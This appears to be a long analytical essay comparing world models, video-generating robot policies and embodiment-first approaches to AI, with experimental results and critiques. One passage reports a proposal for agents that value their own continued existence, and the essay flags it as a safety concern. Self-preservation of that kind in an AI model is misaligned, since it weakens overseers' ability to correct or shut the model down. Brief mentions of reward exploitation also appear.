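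Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings included failures, and the team used no labels for the task or whether it succeeded. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the embedding of the next image from earlier images and actions.

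The team tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier robot policy that they fine-tuned to move towards a goal image. The table gives average success rates in per cent, from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
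| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

The figures are better for comparing models on one task than for comparing tasks. The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so the tests probably differed in difficulty. Octo is also a weak baseline by the standards of late 2026. Even so, the results do show zero-shot control in new rooms with very little robot data.

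The team also tested Cosmos, a generative video model from Nvidia, with the same planning method. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, evaluating 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Cosmos took four minutes with only 80 candidates per round, so each prediction took about 150 times as long. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position in 80 per cent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. The difference in speed supports LeCun's point about computation. The task results are less clear evidence that models predict better using embeddings, because Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from.

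Sixteen seconds per action is still far too slow to respond to a slipping cup. A pick-and-place task took 18 steps, or nearly five minutes, of planning. People also had to supply pictures of intermediate goals, one with the object in the gripper and another with it near its destination. Without these pictures, a planner that looks only a step or two ahead is unlikely to fetch the object, because doing so doesn't yet make the scene look like the final picture.

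Camera position also mattered because the robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer which direction was forward. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test, the correct move was about 10 centimetres, but the model rated a move of about 5 centimetres highest. The robot can correct such an error by replanning and moving again, but that is little help if its first touch knocks the cup over.

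### LeCun's company

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. The article quotes him accepting that language models are getting very good at writing code, and reports his complaint that they lack lasting memory. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still critical in July 2026, when he called language models a dead end at the RAISE conference.

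Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months as an ordinary start-up could. He predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise funding.

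LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that AMI had no product or research result in its own name at that point. The closest thing was VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun and some future colleagues had published in December 2025. It reportedly matched slightly larger VLMs at visual understanding with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This efficiency gain is little evidence of whether the model could help control a robot.

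In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The investment shows that backers take LeCun's programme seriously, but the best public evidence that it works on robots is still the trials he helped publish at Meta.

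### Practising inside a learned game

Planning at every step is slow, but a policy trained beforehand inside a world model can act without searching. The Dreamer series, led by Danijar Hafner, uses this method, and its best-known test is finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, by playing the game without human examples. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4 a stricter test, training it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play without letting it interact with the game. They chose this restriction with robots in mind, because a half-trained policy can break things when it controls a robot.

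A 2-billion-parameter network first learned to predict the next frames from past frames and actions, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the network's predictions using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. This penalty makes it harder for a policy to earn rewards by exploiting errors in those predictions.

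The policy learns to increase the discounted sum of future rewards,

$$R_t=\sum_{n\ge0}\gamma^n r_{t+n},\qquad \gamma=0.997 .$$

A reward 1,000 actions away therefore counts for about 5 per cent of its value, and one 24,000 actions away counts for almost nothing. So the researchers divided the task of getting a diamond into shorter ones, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, and prompted the agent with each in turn.

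Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven of 1,000 hour-long games, but no earlier agent had found any by learning from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, a late step towards finding diamonds, in 29 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for a VLA that the team built on the vision-language model Gemma 3. Even when both systems only imitated the recordings, starting from the video-prediction network worked better than starting from Gemma. At least in this game, learning how scenes change seems to have prepared a network for action better than learning from pictures and text did.

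Dreamer 4 is generative. One component compresses each frame into a small set of numbers from which it can redraw the picture, and the world model generates the numbers for the next frame. This gives Dreamer 4 some of the speed of predicting embeddings, but it is still trained to preserve visual detail. The choice between pixels and representations is therefore less strict than LeCun and Ramanan suggest.

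To measure how much action data the simulator needed, the team also trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of how closely its predictions matched real video, it achieved 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement that came from having all the actions. When the team supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, the simulator still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two other worlds with different scenery and materials, where its training video had no actions.

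This is encouraging for robotics, because a few hours of physical interaction might be enough for a robot to make use of a large stock of video. But Minecraft has the same controls and rules everywhere, while real kitchens vary. Dreamer 4's memory also covers less than ten seconds, and objects in its simulated inventory sometimes change for no reason. The team trained a version on robot video, and people could steer a robot arm in its simulation to flip a bowl or move a towel, but the team did not use it to control a real robot.

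### Video generators that control robots

Nvidia's DreamZero did control real robots. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started from a 14-billion-parameter model that turns a picture into a video, and trained it to generate the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the robot's movements. They call this a world action model. If $h$ is the history of images, $c$ the instruction, $q$ the joint positions, $o$ the future video and $a$ the actions, the model learns

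$$p(o,a\mid h,c,q)=p(o\mid h,c,q)\;p(a\mid o,h,q).$$

The first factor predicts a video of the instruction being carried out. The second is inverse dynamics, which means working out the movements that would produce that video. One network learns both at once. π0.7 also uses generated images to guide movement, but they come from a separate network.

DreamZero generates video of the instruction being carried out and moves the robot to match. It does not compare candidate actions, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the robot pushed a cup instead of lifting it. In that respect it is closer to a policy with a visual plan than to a world model in Spiegel's sense. After each sequence of movements, real camera images replace the generated ones, which stops errors in the video from building up.

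The team trained it on about 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed AgiBot robot, and a separate version on public data from a Franka arm. They tested both versions in new places with new objects. The VLAs in the comparison, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, had also trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. The scores are average progress on each task, in per cent.

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
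|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, practised tasks | 62.2 | 27.4 |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5 | 16.3 |
| Franka, new tasks | 49 | 33 |

The new AgiBot tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, which is close to Spiegel's example of untying a knot. Progress scores count partial success, however. On the new Franka tasks, DreamZero fully succeeded in nine of 40 trials, compared with five for GR00T and three for π0.5. Its lead also shrank after fine-tuning on particular tasks. It then did better than the VLAs only at packing fruit, and about as well at folding shirts and clearing tables.

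Scale improved performance on easy pick-and-place tasks, where a 5-billion-parameter version averaged 21 per cent progress and the 14-billion version averaged 50 per cent. VLAs of similar sizes, trained on the same varied data without earlier robot training, scored zero. Ye and colleagues found that most failures came from the generated video, because the robot closely followed whatever the video showed. If they are right, improving the video generator should directly improve the robot's performance.

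Video of other bodies may help too. Average progress rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent after 12 minutes of video of people doing the new tasks, with no separate record of their movements. The gain is uncertain because the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points. If the errors were independent, the 16-point gain would be only about 1.2 times its standard error.

DreamZero at first took 5.7 seconds to generate one sequence of movements. Running a less accurate version on two powerful graphics processors cut this to 0.15 seconds. The model's memory lasts only about six seconds, and it performs poorly on tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

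Nvidia's Cosmos Policy, also from early 2026, restores some of the comparison between possible actions that DreamZero leaves out. It generates actions, images of their expected results, and estimates of how good those results are, so it can produce several options and choose the best. The Cosmos Policy paper reports high scores in simulation and on real two-armed robots.

### Video generators as simulators

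An agent can also practise in a generated world that responds to its actions, instead of in a physical room. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can explore for a few minutes. Hafner and colleagues note that it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, and that such models still simulate the precise physics of objects poorly. An agent can therefore practise navigation in Genie 3 but can't learn to grip a plate there.

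Testing policies needs less precision than training them. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team used the company's Veo video model to predict how eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy would perform, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The predictions distinguished better policies from worse ones, which is useful to a developer even if the predicted success rates are wrong.

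*Atlas* (2026) announced a model that the start-up World Labs trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional data. The model can reconstruct a real scene from a few pictures, and the company offers it for building robot simulations. World Labs says Atlas improves with more computation and expects that to continue. Because one network learned from all four kinds of data from the start, Spiegel's complaint about separately trained parts does not apply to it. But even a convincing copy of a room only shows where things are, and a simulator must also predict what happens when, for example, a robot leans on the table.

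### Tests of physics and appearance

A video can look right and still be physically wrong. One way to test for this comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. A researcher shows a model two nearly identical videos, one of which breaks a physical rule, and measures its surprise as the total error of its predictions,

$$S=\sum_t\lVert\hat z_t-z_t\rVert_1,$$

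where $\hat z_t$ is the prediction and $z_t$ what the video contained. The model passes if the impossible video has the higher $S$. Guessing would be right half the time.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta used this test in early 2025. The original V-JEPA got 98 per cent right on IntPhys, a set of simple animations in which, for example, an object vanishes behind a screen. Models that predicted pixels were close to chance, as were multimodal language models. This was good evidence for LeCun's design, but the success did not carry over to IntPhys 2, which Meta published a few months later with more complex scenes and moving cameras. People were almost always right on the new test, while most models, including Meta's own, were at or near chance.

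Other researchers test the videos that models generate. In the Physics-IQ study (January 2025), Saman Motamed, Geirhos and colleagues filmed real events, such as objects colliding or sinking, and had models continue the videos. A score of 100 meant matching the real outcome as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other. The best model scored about 30. Sora made the most realistic-looking videos but scored about 10, so appearance was a poor guide to physics. Geirhos knew of these failures when he later expressed confidence in video models. He thinks newer ones, such as Veo 3, are improving quickly, and points to their ability to solve simple mazes without special training.

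In a more controlled test in 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance trained video generators on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple laws. The models were almost perfect at speeds and sizes within the training range, and larger training sets helped them handle new combinations of familiar elements. They failed outside that range, and scaling up did not fix this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching by colour before size or speed. This behaviour resembles that of the network that predicted planetary orbits accurately without learning Newton's law.

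All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and generators have improved a great deal since, so they are weak evidence about what the best ones can do now. Kang's finding is the most likely to last, because it concerns how such models generalize rather than how polished their videos are. But a robot can do without universal laws if its predictions are good enough for the cups and towels it meets, and a very large video collection may contain enough similar cases.

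### Whether world models support Spiegel's argument

These projects support Spiegel on one point. LeCun, Hafner and Ye all concluded that a system acting in the world should predict how the world changes, and they turned to video because text contains too little information about those changes. Ye and colleagues make almost the same criticism of VLAs as Spiegel does, that knowledge from captioned pictures helps a robot decide what to do but not how to move.

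These results give much less support to his claim that research should start from interaction. Assran and colleagues set out to have machines learn "largely by observation". V-JEPA 2 trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, and people operated the robots in those recordings, so the network never acted during training. Most of what Dreamer 4 learned about the effects of actions came from video without action labels. Embodied data was useful in both cases, but it came late and in small amounts.

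Dreamer also provides some evidence that trying things out seems to teach something that watching does not. Every Dreamer 3 agent eventually found diamonds by playing the game, while Dreamer 4, which learned only from recordings, found them in fewer than one game in a hundred. The comparison is rough because Dreamer 3 had simpler controls and could read its inventory directly. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a little corrective experience from the real environment.

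How world models affect the case against generative models depends on which design works better. DreamZero is a scaled generative model, and its largest version did best, so its success is direct evidence against the idea that such models can't learn to move. A JEPA is not generative, because it doesn't produce images or text. If LeCun's approach outperformed video generators, Spiegel would be right that generative models were the wrong route, but the better system would still be a large network trained mainly on passive data.

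Developers are also still building joined systems. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that language models and world models should be combined, because language models reason well about tasks but neglect physical constraints, while world models have the opposite weakness. Meta similarly connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, which then did well at answering questions about videos. Ye and colleagues are more sympathetic to premise 4. They trained DreamZero on video and actions together because they feared that separate parts would not match. However, they did not test a separated version, and DreamZero still relies on text and image encoders that others had trained.

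Ye and colleagues suggest that future world action models could predict touch and force as well as images. Internet video doesn't record touch or force, so these models would need the same scarce touch recordings as other robot policies.

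## Learning through a body from the start

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 learned mostly from recordings. In an embodiment-first approach, the system instead starts by acting through a body, and its skill with pictures and words should develop from that experience.

Alan Turing considered this route in 1948. Brooks's *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* describes Turing's idea of a very large computer remotely controlling a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he thought it too slow and impractical. He recommended starting with games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics instead, and most early AI researchers did much the same.

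### Brooks's layered robots

Early mobile robots typically built an internal map of a room, planned a route on it and then moved. Planning was slow, and the map became wrong as soon as someone moved a chair. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks described robots that mostly did without such a map. He built them in layers, an arrangement known as the subsumption architecture. Each layer connected sensors to motors and worked without the layers above it.

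The lowest layer of his robot Allen avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar reading as a push away from whatever the sonar had detected, roughly

$$\vec F=-\sum_i\frac{\hat u_i}{d_i^{2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance that sonar $i$ measures and $\hat u_i$ the direction it points. A wall half a metre away therefore pushes 16 times as hard as one two metres away. The second layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so and combined it with these pushes. The third looked for distant open space and steered towards it. Allen seemed to explore the laboratory while politely avoiding people, although no part of its program contained a plan to do so.

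Another robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped, and its hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers. The wheels, arm and hand needed no messages from a central planner because each responded to changes the others made in the world.

Brooks accepted some internal representations. Anna Jordanous's 2020 history, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a passage in which he says he allowed "partial models of the world". He objected to the complete symbolic descriptions that other researchers used.

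These robots are awkward for Spiegel's claim that sweeping a floor requires some physical conception of the world. Brooks's first Roomba (2002) cleaned floors with simple reactions and no map, but it could not put away a toy that blocked its path. People had to design each layer by hand, and every new layer could interfere with the others. Reacting to the present scene is also little help to a robot that has to find a cup in a closed cupboard. The approach produced reliable simple behaviour, but nobody extended it to cooking or conversation.

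Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He suggested that agents could act in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments cost much less. Agents that learn by running programs now do roughly what he proposed.

### Robots that develop like children

Brooks next tried to replace handwritten layers with learning. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1994) announced a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience to take on progressively more abstract tasks. The robot, Cog, learned to reach for things it saw and could separate an object from the background by poking it. The project ended after about ten years without reaching the abstract tasks.

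Cog belonged to developmental robotics, in which researchers try to have robots acquire skills in stages, as infants do. A central problem is what such a robot should practise when nobody gives it a task. A reward for surprise does not work well, because a television showing static is always surprising and the robot could watch it forever. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues used learning progress instead. In simplified form, the reward for an activity is

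$$r_t=e_{t-k}-e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the robot's current prediction error for that activity and $e_{t-k}$ its error some time earlier. Static earns nothing because the error never falls, and neither does an activity the robot has mastered. In their 2007 experiment, a robot dog on a baby's play mat moved from random movements to more organized ones, such as biting the toy that it could bite. This was a real answer to the question of motivation, but the robot had only a few built-in actions to choose from.

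Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) set out a more recent version in *A Call for Embodied AI*, with perception, action, memory and learning as the essential components. They object that a language model's foundational training is static, so the model cannot keep revising its knowledge through experience. They want agents that value their own continued existence and their ties to people, and so learn why truth matters. Many AI safety researchers would regard an agent that values its own continued existence as dangerous.

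Paolo and colleagues define embodiment so broadly that a network router qualifies if it senses traffic and adapts to it. Their argument therefore supports interaction more than robots, a position close to Etzioni's. They also expect pre-trained models to provide a foundation, much as inherited abilities do for newborns.

As evidence, they cite Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment with pairs of kittens. One kitten walked and pulled a carousel in which the other rode, so both saw much the same things. Only the active kitten developed normal visually guided behaviour. But Held and Hein also reported that the passive kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room. The experiment shows that action matters, but the recovery is compatible with learning by watching first and acting later.

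### Spiegel's two systems

In The Gradient, Spiegel proposes using one perception system to process text, images and video, and one action system to write, handle objects and move around. He wants separate ways of processing words and pictures to emerge during learning if they are useful, instead of having a designer impose them. He does not specify a network, a training objective or a source of reward.

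On a strict reading, the robot would read with its camera and write by moving a pen. A person writes about 20 words a minute by hand, or one every three seconds. At that speed, a seven-joint arm that receives 50 commands a second would need 1,050 numbers to write one word. A language model often produces a word as a single token. This is an extreme case of the loss of efficiency that Spiegel concedes. On a looser reading, the same network could produce both text tokens and motor commands. RT-2 did that, though it started from separately trained parts.

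### Agents that invented signs

Spiegel supports the idea of emergence with his own experiment. *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris, 2025) simulated how early writing might have begun. Early writing often used pictographs, which are drawings that resemble what they refer to, and many of these later became abstract symbols.

In the first part, five simulated agents learned to choose the right action for each image of a handwritten digit. They then sent each other drawings. The sender received a category as a code and drew two smooth curves, and the receiver had to respond with the action for that category. The receiver used the same network for drawings as for the original images, and at first could not tell which of the two it was given.

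When senders earned rewards for tricking receivers, and receivers lost when they were fooled, the drawings became convincing copies of digits. When both sides gained from communicating, the drawings gradually became abstract marks that the agents could still use to communicate. The agents increasingly received images from each other instead of the dataset, so the marks no longer had to look like digits. A separate classifier recognized the later marks less accurately.

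The second part used ten agents and greyscale photographs from ten categories, including palm trees and rockets. Nobody can make three curves pass for a photograph, so agents that merely reacted to drawings struggled for hundreds of rounds of training. The researchers gave other agents a simple theory of mind, a way to reason about how someone else would see a drawing. A sender made several drawings and preferred one with a high value of

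$$P_{\text{send}}(s\mid r_i)\propto\frac{f_{r_i}(s)}{\sum_{j\ne i}f_{r_j}(s)}.$$

Here $f_r(s)$ measures how strongly drawing $s$ triggers recognition of category $r$. Suppose the only categories are palm trees and spiders. A drawing that scores 0.3 for palm tree and 0.6 for spider gets a ratio of 0.5. One that scores 0.2 for palm tree and 0.05 for spider gets a ratio of 4, so it is the better drawing of a palm tree. Receivers reasoned backwards from the drawing to the likely category, giving extra weight to categories that are hard to draw. Agents used their own perception as a stand-in for everyone else's. They could communicate about half the categories almost immediately.

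The experiment shows that symbols can arise from pictures without any human text. It is much weaker evidence for Spiegel's wider proposal. The agents invented signs, but people had supplied the categories and, in the second part, the method of reasoning about other minds. Each agent also had one perception system but two action systems, a network for drawing and another for choosing actions, which the researchers trained independently.

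It also differs greatly from robot control. Each round was a single choice, so an agent never had to deal with the results of an earlier movement. The agents drew by choosing numbers for a curve, with no arm to control and no friction or obstacles. A more direct test of the proposal would require a robot to use the same action network to handle objects and to make marks about them for another robot.

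### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton propose a broader programme in their 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience". TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarizes how they divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaGo learned by playing games. GPT-3 began the era of human data. The era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

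*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts four features of future agents. They will operate in long streams of experience instead of short conversations. They will observe and act on their environment directly. Their rewards will come from what happens in that environment rather than from a person judging an answer in advance. They will also reason about experience without relying only on human ways of thinking.

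A fitness assistant, for example, might follow someone for months and use changes in heart rate and sleep as rewards, which would require sensors but no arms. Silver and Sutton agree with Spiegel about learning from consequences, but their best example, AlphaProof, gives little reason to think a physical body has to come first, because its environment was a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof also started with about 100,000 proofs written by people before generating about 100 million more through practice.

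### A robot that practises

Robots had learned from rewards long before 2025. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites QT-Opt, a 2018 Google system that learned from more than 580,000 real grasps. QT-Opt learned one basic skill well, but few laboratories could afford the cost.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, applied reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model at Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, repeats these steps.

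1. The robot attempts a task, and a person may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A person labels the attempt a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain until success.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with a label showing whether each action improved the robot's prospects.

The label depends on the advantage. If $V(o_t)$ is the estimated value of the current situation, $r_t$ the reward at each step and $N$ the number of steps considered, the advantage is

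$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

Each step gives a reward of −1. Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 300. The advantage is $-50-300+400=+50$, because the robot progressed faster than expected. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the estimate rises to 500, the advantage is −150. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold are labeled "Advantage: positive", as are all human corrections. When the robot works, its prompt specifies actions with a positive advantage. *ExToken* (2026) notes that the method can therefore use poor attempts as well as good ones.

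Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was about 90 per cent or higher on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In the narrowest test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

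This supports Silver and Sutton's view that a system can improve on its demonstrations by trying things itself. It gives less support to the idea of learning through a body from the start, because $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ began with a pre-trained VLM and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and learned from its own experience only after that.

### What an embodiment-first system would need

A robot that learned everything through experience would have to keep old skills while it acquired new ones. Neural networks tend to lose earlier abilities because training on a new task changes parameters that the old task needs, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that DeepMind published in 2017, adds a penalty:

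$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of parameter $i$, $F_i$ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One network kept much of its skill while learning ten Atari games in turn, but did worse than ten separate networks. Amin and colleagues avoided the problem by restarting from the pre-trained model after each round of practice, because this helped prevent drift. A laboratory can do that if it keeps all its recordings, but it is a poor model of how a robot would learn new chores over many years.

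Exploration is hard because a beginner rarely completes a long task by chance. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row and a beginner makes each one correctly a tenth of the time, it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts, which would take about 63,000 years at 200 seconds per attempt. Learning progress or a sequence of easier tasks can greatly reduce the number of attempts, but the robot still has to avoid breaking dishes or hitting people while it learns. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ explores mostly through small random variations in a policy that already works, and relies on people when it gets stuck. No published system learns household work from random movement in an occupied home.

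A person or a system also has to supply the reward. In the RECAP trials, people judged every attempt. Silver and Sutton suggest a two-level scheme, in which a person sets a general goal and the system learns which measurements to reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they do not explain how this would work, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for a clear table and penalized for broken plates may learn never to touch the plates. A VLM could judge the results, but then the reward would depend on human concepts learned from the web.

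Robots now need much less practice to learn narrow tasks, an improvement in what is called sample efficiency. In 2022 a robot dog using a method called DayDreamer learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, with no simulator or demonstrations. For $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, two rounds of 300 attempts each at folding T-shirts and shorts increased successes per hour by 50 per cent. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the practice took at most about 33 hours of robot time. The dog is closer to what embodiment-first researchers want, but walking is far from reading a recipe. The folding robot was efficient because its model had already learned so much.

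Simulation can supply more practice. Paolo and colleagues expect simulators to replace datasets as the main concern of AI development. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of copies at once. Simulations of grasping and cloth are much less accurate, so housework would also need large fleets of real robots, whereas the folding experiment used four.

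The robot's sensors would have to record touch, which existing datasets mostly lack. The sensors would also have to survive years of contact and warn the robot before it damages itself. People have pain to warn them and skin that heals. Five-fingered robot hands with touch sensors exist, but no general-purpose robot has a whole-body covering nearly as sensitive and durable as human skin.

Finally, researchers would need to test whether experience produced a new concept. They could give a robot boxes with hidden weights that make some tip over in an unusual way, without naming the property. After a few examples, they would check whether the robot can recognize another such box by pushing it, use the property for a different purpose, and remember it a month later. They could also check whether it can invent a sign that helps another robot. The writing experiment tests a version of the last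 step, and ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn the rules of unfamiliar games. No widely used robot benchmark combines these steps.

### Would pre-training be a better start?

No embodiment-first system comes close to matching a pre-trained model across a broad range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra can write software, discuss biology and stack blocks, while the robots that learned mainly through experience have a handful of skills. Spiegel can answer that this gap reflects unequal investment. He says generative models succeeded because they "scaled effectively on hardware we already had". Brooks (1991) similarly complained in *Intelligence Without Reason* that computer architecture had strongly influenced theories of thought. Unequal funding is a good reason not to declare embodiment-first learning impossible, but it does not show that more money would make it work.

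A different objection comes from people with severe impairments. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported in 2002 that children with spinal muscular atrophy, some of whom have never walked or crawled, generally have normal intelligence. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became a celebrated writer. Human reasoning therefore doesn't seem to require skilled hands, walking or any particular sense.

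But these children still look around, ask for things and see how people respond, and Keller learned words through touch. Every human brain is also the product of long evolution in bodies. The cases count against the claim that reasoning requires extensive physical manipulation, but it may still require some interaction. They provide little evidence about controlling movement.

The most practical objection is that learning through a body from the start takes more physical practice. A pre-trained robot that already recognizes a teapot can spend its practice on pouring. Turing's own idea of "cultural search" also makes pre-training seem less artificial than Spiegel suggests. Turing thought that people learn largely from others, and text is a record of what others learned. A child would be in danger if they had to rediscover the concepts of "poison" and "electricity" through experience.

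Supporters of learning from experience have a strong counterexample in AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, began with human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Human games had helped at first and then become a limitation, and concepts learned from the web could do the same.

AlphaGo Zero, however, played 4.9 million games in three days, and a computer could reset the board and identify the winner instantly. One robot would need 31 years to make 4.9 million attempts at folding a shirt, at 200 seconds each. A thousand robots could finish in under two weeks if people or machines crumpled the shirts and judged the folds, but they would have practised only one chore.

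A fairer test would train identical robots on the same tasks for the same number of hours, starting some from a web-trained model and others from a network that had learned only through bodies. The web-trained robots would almost certainly lead at first. Spiegel's case would become much stronger if the body-trained robots learned the hidden property of the boxes from fewer examples, or kept improving after the web-trained robots had stopped.
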